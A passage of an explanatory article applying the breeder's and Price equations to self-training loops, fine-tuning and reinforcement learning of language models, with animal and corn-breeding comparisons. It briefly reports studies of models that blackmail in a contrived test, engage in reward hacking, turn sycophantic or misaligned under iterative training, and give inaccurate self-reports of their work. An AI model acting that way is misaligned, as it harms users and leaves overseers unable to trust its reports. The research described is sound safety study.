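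Noise in measuring the trait matters most when the same noisy score both picks the answers and measures S. Suppose a grader rates how polite each answer is, and 60 per cent of the variance in its ratings comes from real differences in politeness and the rest from random error. If the filter keeps the answers with the highest ratings, it keeps some because the grader rated them too highly. For normally distributed scores, a measured S of 10 then corresponds to a real difference of only 6. A model that fits the kept answers perfectly has an R of 6, so the realised heritability appears to be 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary heritability, with the grader's errors in place of environmental effects such as good feed. Scoring the kept answers again, with fresh errors, would give an S of about 6 and restore the ratio to 1.

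Noise that is unrelated to which answers pass the filter does not lower the ratio of R to S on average, but it can make individual results useless when S is small. If S and the true R are both 0.5, and the error in R is one point either way, the measured ratio could be anything from −1 to 3. It is better to compare R with the forecast directly, or to combine many rounds before dividing.

Transmission bias can also push the ratio up or down, since fine-tuning may change a model's average even without selection. The control is to train on answers kept at random. If the model's answers become 10 words shorter on average after training on random answers and 35 words shorter after training on selected ones, selection accounts for 25 words of the decline. A developer can run this control on an exact copy of the same model, which is a closer match than any breeder's control herd.

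### Selection within prompts and across prompts

A filter like the one used for the weather-reporting model *Zephyrus-R1* can make the kept answers shorter on average than the pool in two ways. It can favor shorter answers to the same question, or it can keep more answers to easy questions, which tend to be shorter.

In this invented example, half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The model writes the same number of answers to each prompt, and the filter keeps every correct answer.

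| Prompts | Average length of all answers | Share correct | Average length of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 words | 90% | 190 words |
| Hard | 600 words | 10% | 560 words |

Answers in the pool average 400 words. The kept answers average 190 words on easy prompts and 560 on hard ones. Nine-tenths of them come from easy prompts, so the kept set averages 0.9 × 190 + 0.1 × 560 = 227 words, and S is −173. Suppose the fine-tuned model exactly matches the kept answers' average length on each kind of prompt. It then averages 375 words on the original mixture of prompts, so R is −25 and the realised heritability, R/S, is about 0.14.

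The training worked properly, but most of the −173 came from the filter dropping hard prompts, which does not train the model to answer any particular prompt more briefly. If correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt had been equally long, S would still have been −160 and R would have been zero. Difficulty affects both answer length and the chance of selection, as good nutrition affected both weight and fertility in the earlier animal example.

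Subtracting the averages prompt by prompt fixes this. On easy prompts the correct answers are 10 words shorter than the average of all answers to those prompts, and on hard prompts they are 40 words shorter. Weighting both kinds equally gives an S of −25, which matches the response. *value dynamics* measures spread and agreement within each prompt's pool before averaging over prompts, so differences between prompts do not enter its forecast.

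Selection across prompts may still have some effect, because a model uses the same parameters for every question. After training almost entirely on short answers to easy prompts, it might become briefer on hard ones too. A fuller forecast would give each kind of selection its own slope:

R = b_within · S_within + b_across · S_across

If the model imitates well, b_within should be close to 1. b_across has no obvious theoretical value, but a developer could estimate it by fine-tuning on unfiltered answers to the easy prompts alone and then measuring length on the whole mixture.

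Related evidence comes from training on another model's answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning data for Google's Gemini. Two of the traits they examined were confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. They found small sets of prompts for which taking the answers from a different teacher model removed these traits, while dropping the prompts did not. One possible reason is that new answers give the model examples of different behaviour, whereas dropping prompts leaves it to learn from the first teacher's remaining answers. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples carry the traits, but their result suggests that a developer may not be able to remove a behaviour by removing the questions on which it seems to arise.

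### What happens to the ratio when training restarts

Realised heritability is meant to measure how well a population, or a model, passes on a selected difference. But when each round of training restarts from the original model, realised heritability falls from round to round even if the procedure stays the same. The calculation below is an invented illustration, not a published result.

Let d be the current model's deviation from the original model's average, so that d starts at zero. The current model writes the pool, which averages d, and the filter produces a kept set that averages d + S. The developer then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it on the kept set. If fine-tuning covers a share c of the distance from the original model to the kept average, the new deviation is

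d′ = c(d + S)

In continued training, the developer starts from the current model and needs to cover only the distance S, so the new deviation is d + cS. With c = 0.8 and S = −5 in every round, the two procedures give these results:

| Round | Restarted: deviation | Restarted: R/S | Continued: deviation | Continued: R/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.80 | −4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −7.2 | 0.64 | −8 | 0.80 |
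| 3 | −9.8 | 0.51 | −12 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −17.9 | 0.11 | −40 | 0.80 |

The restarted models approach −20 but never pass it. The limit is cS/(1 − c), where each round's selection only offsets what incomplete training loses. It is very sensitive to c, with a share of 0.5 giving a limit of −5 and a share of 0.9 giving −45. With a perfect fit, c = 1, there is no limit, and restarting gives the same results as continuing.

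The ratio of R to S falls from 0.80 to 0.11, although the filter is as strict as before and fine-tuning still covers 80 per cent of the distance from the original model to the selected outputs. The ratio falls because that distance now includes the changes made in earlier rounds, which the original model lacks. An observer who knew only R and S might mistakenly conclude that the trait had almost stopped responding to selection.

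A control run in the second round shows this. Fine-tuning the original model on unselected answers from the current model would give 0.8 × (−4) = −3.2. Fine-tuning it on the selected answers gives −7.2. The difference is −4, and dividing it by S gives 0.80. In the Price equation, restarting from the original model adds a transmission bias of −(1 − c)d, which pulls each new model back towards the original. Dividing the new model's deviation from the original by the kept set's deviation from the original also gives −7.2/−9 = 0.80.

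Some developers restart but also keep the training data from earlier rounds, as *CUA-Master* does. If every round adds an equal amount of data, the older, less extreme answers slow the change in the average. With the same c and S, the deviations in the first three rounds would be −4, −5.6 and −6.6, and they would approach the same limit of −20 extremely slowly.

All these figures are based on a constant S. In real loops, S often changes, partly because the spread of the answers can shrink as selection continues.

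### Reinforcement learning and the Price equation

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards and need not sort answers into those kept and those dropped. The Price equation can describe this too, with a weight based on reward in place of the number of offspring. If training only multiplied each answer's probability by its weight w and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, the average of a trait z would change by Cov(w, z)/w̄, with no transmission term.

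*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that certain reinforcement-learning methods follow the replicator equation, a model of selection in which options with above-average payoffs gain share and the others lose it. It also calls the Price equation an "accounting correspondence" rather than a separate law of change, much as the equation's critics in biology have done.

A neural network cannot usually change the probability of one answer by itself, because each parameter affects many answers. Let T be the average of a trait and J the expected reward, both of which depend on the parameters. For a small step of size η in the direction that raises J fastest,

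change in T ≈ η · (∇T · ∇J)

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to every parameter. The product is positive when parameter changes that increase the reward also tend to increase the trait. It is similar to Robertson's genetic covariance because both include only the association between trait and success that can pass to the next generation or model. Both can differ from the association observed among the animals or answers.

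The ordinary covariance between a trait and reward, measured over answers to the same prompt, can predict a change in the opposite direction to the one that training produces. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) analyses an idealised version of policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning that follows the slope of the expected reward. It splits the model's behaviour into independent components, or modes, some of which respond much more strongly than others to the same change in parameters. The covariance weights every mode equally and includes a residual that the model's parameters cannot initially transmit. The actual response weights each mode by how readily it moves and does not include the residual.

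Suppose one mode contributes +1 to the covariance and has a response weight of 10, while another contributes −3 and has a weight of 1. The covariance is −2, so the breeder's equation predicts a decline for any positive value of the heritability h². But the response is proportional to 10 − 3 = 7, so the trait increases.

The paper applied its weighted formula to answer length in three settings, using measurements made before training, and the formula correctly predicted the direction of the early change in all three. In one setting, a small model had to answer mathematics problems within 32 tokens (pieces of text). The formula predicted shorter answers, and the average length fell from 28.8 tokens to 8.0 by the fifth training step. Almost all of the predicted change came from a single mode connected with the format of the answer. This evidence is limited, because there were only three settings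 and predicting the direction of a change is a weaker test than predicting its size. Still, the result qualifies the idea that a model can inherit everything in its selected outputs, which holds when training continues until the model fits those outputs. In the first steps, the part of a trait that responds may be small and unrepresentative, as the genetic part of an animal's trait can be.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same kind of question for traits in general during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper mainly aims to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, meaning tendencies that conflict with what developers or users want.

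Theorists have also used the Price equation to connect learning with evolution more broadly. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, extends an earlier model that combines natural selection with reinforcement learning within an individual's lifetime. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for many learning methods:

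Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and the metric M rescales the movement according to the curvature of that slope. The bias b covers momentum and changes in the frame of reference, and ξ is noise. The law applies to both natural selection and Newton's method, so it is useful for comparing them. Because it describes changes in parameters, forecasting a trait such as length also requires knowing how the trait depends on them.

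*PRICE-RL*, an algorithm presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds the Price equation into training itself. It designs biological sequences such as proteins, and divides every update into two parts. The selection part makes the model favour variants that it already produces. The transmission part moves it towards new ones. The algorithm then tracks the ratio

ρₜ = |g_S| / (|g_S| + |g_T|)

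where |g_S| and |g_T| are the sizes of the two parts. This ρₜ has nothing to do with the correlation ρ between a judge and a trait. A value near 1 means that the update consists almost entirely of selection among existing variants. A controller steers the ratio towards a target that depends on how smoothly the reward varies between similar sequences.

On a set of 149,361 protein variants, *PRICE-RL* tied with AdaLead, an existing search method, after 500 measurements and beat it by 12.4 per cent after 8,000. The ratio also worked as an alarm for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. In all 16 runs with a deliberately weak stand-in for the true reward, the ratio gave a warning, on average 18.6 rounds before an alarm based on the stand-in's variance.

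The two parts also added up to the whole update in all 1,600 checks, but any exact decomposition must do this, so the result confirms the programming, not the theory. The comparison with AdaLead and the early warnings are better evidence that the division is useful. Neither tests the breeder's equation, because *PRICE-RL* uses the two terms to control an update and does not predict a trait's average by assuming a fixed heritability.

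## How well has the equation predicted experiments with models?

The most direct test so far is the LessWrong project that trained small models towards or away from gambling. Its author predicted the effect of each round of selection and then measured the new model. Other researchers have trained models repeatedly without selection, checked how much of a selected advantage was real, or fitted the equation to results they already had.

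### One round at a time

The gambling project used Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. In some runs the trait was a tendency towards insecure code instead of a taste for gambles. The author measured this tendency by asking the trained model three fixed questions about its own coding habits and having the original model score the answers from 0 to 1. The scores therefore reflect how the model describes its code, which may differ from the code it writes. The author also varied the judge, the source of the candidate answers and the source of the alternatives the judge compared them with.

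The project's one-round rule predicts that the new model's average will equal the average of the outputs kept for training. Over 340 rounds, its predictions were off by 0.081 on average, or about 8 percentage points for gambling. Predicting no change was off by 0.128, so the rule reduced the error by a little over a third, which is a modest gain.

One likely reason is that many rounds had little change to forecast. Selection changed the models mostly in the first rounds, and then they levelled off. Once a model chooses the gamble in nearly every answer, the kept answers look like the rest of the pool, and both forecasts give almost the same number. The remaining change is largely noise from estimating the trait with a limited number of answers.

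The rule sets the realised heritability to 1, while predicting "no change" amounts to setting it to 0. The two errors show that 1 predicts better than 0, but not that 1 is the best value. Finding the best value would require estimating it from some of the runs and testing it on the others.

The rule also differs from R = S when some candidates come from another model. Suppose a model gambles 90 per cent of the time, and half the pool comes from a second model that gambles 30 per cent of the time, so the pool averages 60 per cent. If the judge's choices don't depend on gambling, S is zero and R = S predicts no change, but the first model still falls from 90 to 60 per cent when it imitates the kept answers. Biologists would call this migration. The project's rule accounts for it because it uses the average of the kept answers, not the difference between that average and the pool's.

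### A whole run from first-round measurements

The project's longer forecasts are more impressive. The author measured the spread of the answers, the judge's agreement with the trait and the make-up of the pool in the first round only, then applied the equation repeatedly without updating those figures. The forecasts of the final value were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for forecasts that assumed no change. The equation's error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, while the error from assuming no change grew from 0.31 to 0.43.

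A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat in runs where the trait changes a lot. A harder baseline uses only the direction of the judge's preference and predicts that the trait will end near the top or bottom of its scale. If that baseline did almost as well as the equation, the measured spread and the size of the agreement would add little to the prediction.

To imitate the irregular paths of real runs, the author added noise to the simulation's trait measurements, judge's picks and training. The simulated runs had about as much total round-to-round movement as the real ones (0.709 against 0.648) and changed direction about as often (1.22 times per run against 1.20). Their final values were about as spread out (standard deviation 0.387 against 0.370). Some of this match was expected, because the author based the size of the noise on errors in the measured runs. The simulation's 80 per cent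 ranges contained 89 per cent of the real final values, so they were slightly too wide.

Most of the remaining error came from changes in the judge's agreement during a run. Agreement depends on the answers being judged, and training changes those answers. For example, a judge might prefer clear explanations, and a model's risky answers might at first be the clearer ones. If training makes the cautious answers equally clear, the judge stops favouring risk, although its standards have not changed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices), such changes made the trait rise in some runs and fall in others, so a forecast that assumed fixed agreement could not have told them apart.

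Two further experiments deliberately altered the measured quantities. In one, a model's answers had become so uniform that the judge had nothing to choose between, and the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait moved in the direction the judge favoured. In the other, a program that always picked the least risky answers replaced the judge, and the trait began to fall after climbing near the top of the scale. The equation predicts both results, but each comes from a single experiment. The project covers only two traits, two fairly small models and short runs.

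### How much of a selected advantage is real?

A realised heritability of 1 cannot be right when the score used to pick the winner is unreliable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the breeder's equation on this problem. Each model kept its parameters fixed and rewrote its instruction for a task, such as sorting questions by type. In each round, it wrote four new versions, tried them on a small set of test items, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction.

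A kept instruction passes to the next round word for word, so nothing is lost in copying. The loss comes from measurement, since the rewrite with the highest score is often one that was lucky with the test items. Heritability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the rewrites:

h² = s²/(s² + v/n)

where s² is the variance of the real differences, v is the noise variance for a single test item, and n is the number of items. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and v is 0.05. With 16 items, h² is about 0.22. With 256 items it is about 0.82.

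Hu and Tang tested the formula, which predicts what share of the winning rewrite's measured advantage is real, by scoring every rewrite on 600 further items. They repeatedly split these items into a small set for picking the winner and used the rest to measure its real advantage over the other rewrites from the same round. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 items for picking, the predicted share was off by 0.064 on average. It tended to be too high, because a few very bad rewrites made the real differences far from normally distributed. Using the actual distribution cut the error to 0.034. With 16 items for picking, 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's measured advantage was real.

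That check took its inputs from the same data the equation was used to explain, so it supports the form of the equation more than its use in forecasting. A harder version used only data available at that point in the loop, and its average error was 0.10. Hu and Tang also used a separate pilot experiment to estimate how much the gains from the first accepted rewrites would be overstated. With 16 items, they estimated an average of 9.0 points and observed 9.1. Their estimates for individual tasks were much less accurate. For one task they estimated 5.9 points and observed 1.9, and for another they estimated 7.0 and observed 12.9.

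Even a correct selection term did not guarantee improvement. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites were better than the instruction they came from, and in some settings the average rewrite was more than 13 points worse. This average drop from parent to rewrite is a transmission bias. If the rewrites average 5 points worse than their parent, and the chosen one is really 3 points better than the average rewrite, it is still 2 points worse than the parent, even though selection worked.

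The formula also assumes fresh test items, but most such loops reuse the same ones. In a larger study, for which Hu and Tang set their hypotheses in advance, the loops' final scores on 16 reused items were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Anyone who used the loop's own score to measure the response to selection would report a large gain even where most of it was luck.

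The gambling project mostly avoids this problem because a judge picks the answers and a separate score measures the trait, so errors in that score don't usually affect which answers are kept. This may be one reason why assuming a realised heritability of 1 works tolerably there but would fail badly in a loop that tests instructions on 16 items.

In some loops the equation gives no reason to expect a response. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) examined an evolutionary search in which language models propose solutions and report on their own work. It found no evidence that the search favoured proposals with more accurate reports (1,214 selection events) or that accurate reporting was inherited (1,018 pairs of parent and offspring). With S and h² both near zero, the equation predicts that selection will produce little or no change in the accuracy of reports, however much it improves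 the solutions.

### Training without a filter

If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own answers, S is zero apart from chance, and the breeder's equation predicts no directional change. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* provides a large test. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation does nothing further.) The researchers first fine-tuned a model on examples of one of seven traits:

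- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, such as reckless financial advice
- hopelessness
- luckiness, or superstitious optimism
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- pessimism about the chip company Nvidia's shares
- misanthropy

The resulting seed model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on. Each new model normally started again from the original model. A separate language model scored the trait from 1 to 100 on answers to 12 test prompts. The researchers called a trait amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later.

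Without selection (S = 0), the recursion for restarted training reduces to d′ = cd, where d is the trait's distance from the original model and c is the share of that distance that training reproduces. The trait should hold steady if c is 1 and fade if c is smaller. The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 examples, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits often faded when each round used only a few dozen examples. More examples probably raise c, and they also reduce the effect of chance.

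When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers to questions, the trait was amplified in 12 of 270 trials. Five of these involved bliss, five Nvidia and two misalignment. In the clearest cases with the largest model, the trait was amplified with 30 documents per round but stayed stable or declined with more. Chance may explain some of the 12. With so few documents, one unusually extreme batch can raise the next model's average, and the definition of amplification uses the highest score from any late round, so a noisy run has several chances to qualify.

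Chance doesn't explain all of the amplification, though. The researchers took configurations in which ordinary question-and-answer training had amplified a trait and repeated them from the same seed model with new random seeds. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats. Because the researchers had picked these configurations for their extreme results, some repeats were expected to show less amplification. But the rate depended heavily on the trait: hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 repeats and luckiness in none of 20. Training therefore seems to have reliably increased hopelessness in some of the hopeless models.

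A curved relation between one model and the next could produce such paths. Suppose a model that scores 30 for hopelessness produces a successor that scores 20, while one that scores 60 produces a successor that scores 75. The trait would fade in the first line of models and grow in the second, although neither has a filter. There is some evidence that the curve is steep. Fourteen training examples were enough to pass a hopelessness score of 5, sixteen to pass 40 and eighteen to pass 80. When the researchers also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 repeats amplified the trait. They note that many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

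Most of these traits stayed stable even without restarts. In a version of the document experiment where each round continued from the previous model, no trait was amplified, as the equation predicts when S is zero. Hopelessness was again the exception, this time in question-and-answer training, where it grew in 16 of 30 repeats from the same seed model when training was continued and in 20 of 30 with restarts.

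A rising score did not always mean more of the intended trait. Some "lucky" models reached nearly the maximum by writing little except luck-related emojis, and some hopeless ones repeated the same apology. The equation tracks only the average score, so it does not indicate when the answers have degenerated.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, provide figures for testing the recursion more closely. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any output containing words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains. In answers to questions about choosing an animal, the original model never mentioned owls, while the model trained to prefer them always did. The next generation mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers and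 the tenth in 21.1 per cent.

If c stayed at 0.556, its value in the first step, the tenth generation would mention owls in only about 0.3 per cent of answers. The actual decline from the first generation to the tenth corresponds to a c of about 0.90 per step. So the recursion predicts the direction correctly, but the value of c from the first step gives a very poor forecast. The first model had trained on text about owls and every later one only on numbers, which might be one reason the first step differed. The decay may also be different in other chains, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for the unusually large share of the first model's output that passed the filter.

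The result also depended on whether the models were tested with their usual system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. The tenth-generation models had trained with this prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the models no longer mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-preferring models. Realised heritability calculated from the answers alone would have been zero without the prompt and nonzero with it.

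### Preference training as selection

*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* studied seven traits and found reliable amplification only with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers came from the most recent model and the rejected ones from the original model, a setup meant to imitate users who always like the newest version best.

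This is still selection, even though no judge read the answers, because a rule favoured answers by their source. Suppose the newest model scores 60 for luckiness and the original scores 20. A pool with equal numbers of answers from each averages 40, and the preferred half, from the newest model, averages 60, so S is 20. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers would not change the newest model's average, which is already 60. DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers, so its average can rise above 60.

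This explains why restarting matters so much here. Let D be the newest model's distance from the original, and suppose that one round of DPO moves a model by gD, where g is a constant. Continued training starts at D and reaches (1 + g)D. Restarted training starts at zero and reaches only gD. With g = 0.5 and a distance of 10 at the start, the two procedures give:

| Round | Continued: distance from the original | Restarted: distance from the original |
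|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 1.3 |

These figures are invented. Continued training increases the trait for any positive g, while restarted training increases it only if g is greater than 1. In the continued column, the realised heritability is 1 in every round because S and the response are both half of D. The growth accelerates because S increases as the newest model moves away from the original.

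The experiments broadly agree with the equation. In continued DPO, luckiness and bliss rose strongly, misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely changed, so g would have to differ between traits. When each round restarted from the original model, amplification disappeared in nearly every configuration. When the researchers took the rejected answers from the model before the newest one, the trait still rose. The same reasoning predicts this rise, with each step depending on the size of the previous step.

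In the exception, which used a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and a large set of answers per round, restarted DPO raised the trait, but only until the second round. The simple account can't explain this, because with a fixed g the trait would either keep growing or fade. Instead, g probably falls as training goes on, because DPO changes the model less once the model clearly separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Nobody measured g in advance, so the comparison supports the predicted pattern of the changes but not their predicted size.

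### Image guidance as a stand-in for selection

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, applied the breeder's equation itself to an image model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on captioned pictures, had it draw a new picture for every caption, and trained the next model on the new pictures. Each of the six rounds restarted from the same original model. They used four sets of pictures: Pokémon characters, simple drawings in one style, butterflies and faces.

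The images deteriorated in every set, and the setting that mattered most was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the caption steers the picture. As the model draws, it repeatedly makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and combines them:

prediction used = prediction without caption + scale × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

At a scale of 7.5, a common choice, the pictures developed garish colours and repeated patterns over the rounds. At 1.0 they became blurry. For the Pokémon pictures, a scale of 2.5 slowed both kinds of damage.

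Yoon and colleagues chose high-frequency power, which measures the amount of fine detail in an image, as the trait. They treated guidance as a form of selection that ranks images by this trait and keeps only one slice of the ranking. A guidance scale of 7.5 corresponded to keeping the top 5 per cent, 2.5 to keeping about half with a slight preference for detail, and 1.0 to keeping 30 per cent from the lower end.

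They then proved that under such selection the average eventually moves by the same amount every round. The proof assumes a normally distributed trait whose variance has two parts, an inherited part and an environmental part, σ_E². Let c₁ be the distance of the selected slice's average from the overall average, in standard deviations, and let c₂ be the variance within the slice divided by the overall variance.

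1. Selection reduces the total variance, σ_P², to c₂σ_P².
2. The next round inherits all of this remaining variance and adds fresh environmental variance, so its total is c₂σ_P² + σ_E².
3. After several rounds the total settles at σ_E²/(1 − c₂). The inherited share, which is the heritability, settles at c₂.
4. The selection differential is then c₁σ_P. Multiplying it by the heritability gives a steady movement of c₁c₂σ_E/√(1 − c₂) per round.

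The average can keep moving because the environmental part restores some of the spread that selection removes. If σ_E were zero, the spread would shrink every round and the average would gradually stop moving.

For their simulation, Yoon and colleagues set the environmental standard deviation to 0.25 and chose exact cut-offs for each slice. Putting these into the theorem gives the following values:

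| Guidance scale | Slice kept | c₁ | Heritability, c₂ | Movement per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.13 | +0.069 |
| 2.5 | 41%, from the middle upwards | 0.58 | 0.14 | +0.021 |
| 1.0 | 30%, from the lower end | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.042 |

The simulated averages followed the measured ones closely over the six rounds, and Yoon and colleagues say their theory can accurately predict how the detail changes. But the guidance formula does not imply that a scale of 7.5 should correspond to the top 5 per cent, or that 2.5 should correspond to 41. They chose the slices to represent the three settings, with two adjustable cut-offs for each curve of six rounds. The simulation was therefore fitted to the results rather than used to forecast them, and with that much freedom, a close match to three fairly smooth curves is weak evidence for the theory.

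The match also cannot establish the heritability, because the change in the trait depends only on the product of heritability and the selection differential. For the highest guidance scale, the theorem combines a selection differential of 0.55 with a heritability of 0.13. A differential of 0.14 with a heritability of 0.5 would produce the same change of 0.07 per round. The gambling project's author measured the kept answers before training and so could tell such cases apart.

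The simulation's starting values are also a problem. The original images had an average of 0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.056. The simulation treats all of this measured spread as inherited and then adds environmental spread, which raises the total standard deviation to about 0.26, more than four times the measured value. In a normal distribution with this average and total standard deviation, nearly half the images would fall below zero, but power is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. Unless the scale has been shifted, the assumption of normality is badly wrong for this trait.

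The low setting also probably does not involve selection at all. The training loop discarded no pictures, so there was no separate kept set. If S for guidance is instead defined as the average detail in guided pictures minus the average in pictures that the same model draws at a scale of 1.0, then S is zero by definition at 1.0, where the guidance formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the caption. The pictures still became blurry, which looks more like a transmission bias, a loss of detail in learning and redrawing the images, than the effect of a breeder keeping the blurriest 30 per cent.

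This definition would at least allow a real forecast. A researcher could generate pictures from one model at several guidance scales, measure the differences in detail, and predict the next model's average before training it. The researcher could also choose the slices using the first two rounds and predict the other four. Slices chosen for one set of pictures might not suit another, since the best guidance scale was 2.5 for the Pokémon characters and the drawings but 1.5 for the faces and butterflies.

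## What happens over many rounds?

The breeder's equation predicts one generation at a time. Multiplying the first response by ten usually overestimates the change over ten generations, because selection reduces the variation it depends on. Once a filter has kept mostly short answers, the next pool contains fewer long ones to drop, so the selection differential S shrinks even if the filter is equally strict. The gambling models levelled off after a few rounds for this reason. A forecast over many rounds has to update the trait's spread after each one.

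### How quickly selection uses up the spread

If a trait is normally distributed and a breeder keeps everything above a cut-off, the variance falls from σ² to

σ′² = σ²(1 − i(i − x))

Here i is the selection intensity and x is the distance of the cut-off from the old average, in standard deviations. When the top half is kept, x is 0 and i is 0.80, so the kept half has 36 per cent of the original variance and 60 per cent of the original standard deviation.

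Suppose a developer keeps the better half of a very large pool in every round, the judge ranks answers perfectly by the trait, and the new model always matches the kept average. The forecast then depends on whether the model reproduces the shape of the kept set, which is the upper half of a bell curve. If it does so exactly, after four rounds it will produce only answers from the top sixteenth of the original distribution. If it produces a new bell curve with the same average and variance as the kept set, each round raises the average by 60 per cent as much as the round before. The table shows how far the average is above its starting point, in standard deviations of the original distribution.

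| Round | Forecast with constant spread | Kept distribution reproduced exactly | New normal curve each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 3.19 | 1.97 | 1.74 |

The forecast that assumes constant spread is more than 60 per cent too high by the fourth round. The last two columns differ because a new normal curve has fewer extreme answers than the long tail it replaces. With a new curve each round, the average can never rise by more than 2.01 standard deviations in total. R/S is 1 throughout both columns, so a trait can stop changing while the model still inherits everything the filter selects.

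### Why the Illinois corn kept responding

Animals and plants that reproduce sexually regain much of the lost variance because offspring receive new combinations of their parents' genes. Two tall parents, for example, may owe their height to different genes. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes the usual way to forecast this, the infinitesimal model, which assumes infinitely many unlinked genes with tiny effects. In this model, selection reduces the variance between families, but only inbreeding changes the variance within them.

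Under that model, for a trait that depends only on genes, breeding from the top half raises the average by 2.71 standard deviations in four generations. The average then keeps rising by about 0.62 standard deviations per generation, without limit, because half of the original variance reappears within families each generation.

The Illinois corn experiment, whose early figures gave a realised heritability of 0.76, has tested the effects of repeated selection for more than a century. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) recounts that C. G. Hopkins began it in 1896 with a single variety and split it into lines selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Breeders kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment, and by 2005 they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*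 reports that oil content started at 4 to 6 per cent and reached 20 per cent in the high line and 1 per cent in the low line. By generation 61, the two lines already differed by about 34 times the original spread.

The high-oil line gained 2.2 grams of oil per kilogram in each of the first nine generations and still gained 1.6 grams per generation between generations 59 and 100. Its realised heritability fell from 0.50 in the first period to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, so the selection differential, S, must have grown from roughly 4 grams to roughly 20. A 1929 report had already found that the standard deviation among ears was rising in the high lines and falling in the low ones. The extra variation was probably mostly environmental, since Dudley reports no significant change in the high line's genetic variance between generations 69 and 98. Someone predicting the line's progress from its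 realised heritability alone would have wrongly expected it to stall.

The low-oil line lost 2.1 grams of oil per generation at first but showed no detectable decline after generation 76, because the kernels had almost no oil left.

Dudley's preferred explanation for the high line's long response is that many genes affect oil and that their favourable versions were rare at the start. Later estimates put the average frequency of these versions at about 20 per cent, with at least 50 genes involved. The chance that a given plant in the original field carried only favourable copies of 50 such genes was about 1 in 10⁷⁰. No breeder could have picked such a plant, but repeated crossing can gradually produce something like it. As rare versions become common, they also add more to the variance, which makes up for the variance lost when selection fixes others. New mutations and interactions between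 genes may have helped too. Farming practice also helped, as nitrogen fertiliser, introduced in generation 53, raised the high-protein line's response from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per generation.

A single model that trains on its own answers has no equivalent of crossing. It may still generalise to answers unlike any that were kept, and developers can combine models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, merged specialised language models in a way that kept each one's strongest contribution, and the merged models outperformed every parent. But training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents.

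### Training only on preferred outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where such a loop ends when people select the outputs, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round the model produces K outputs and a user picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, meaning how much the user likes it. The next model trains only on the outputs users picked.

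When K is large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r and divides it by the average of e^r. By the Price equation, the average of e^r itself then rises by its variance divided by its average. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

rise in the average of e^r ≥ [(K − 1)/K] × Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The average keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, so it approaches the maximum and the variance shrinks to zero.

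If half of a model's outputs are good (e^r = 3) and half are poor (e^r = 1), and K is large, the share of good outputs rises from 50 per cent to 75, 90, 96 and 99 per cent over four rounds. The early gains are large because the two kinds start out equally common, and the gains shrink as fewer poor outputs remain to reject.

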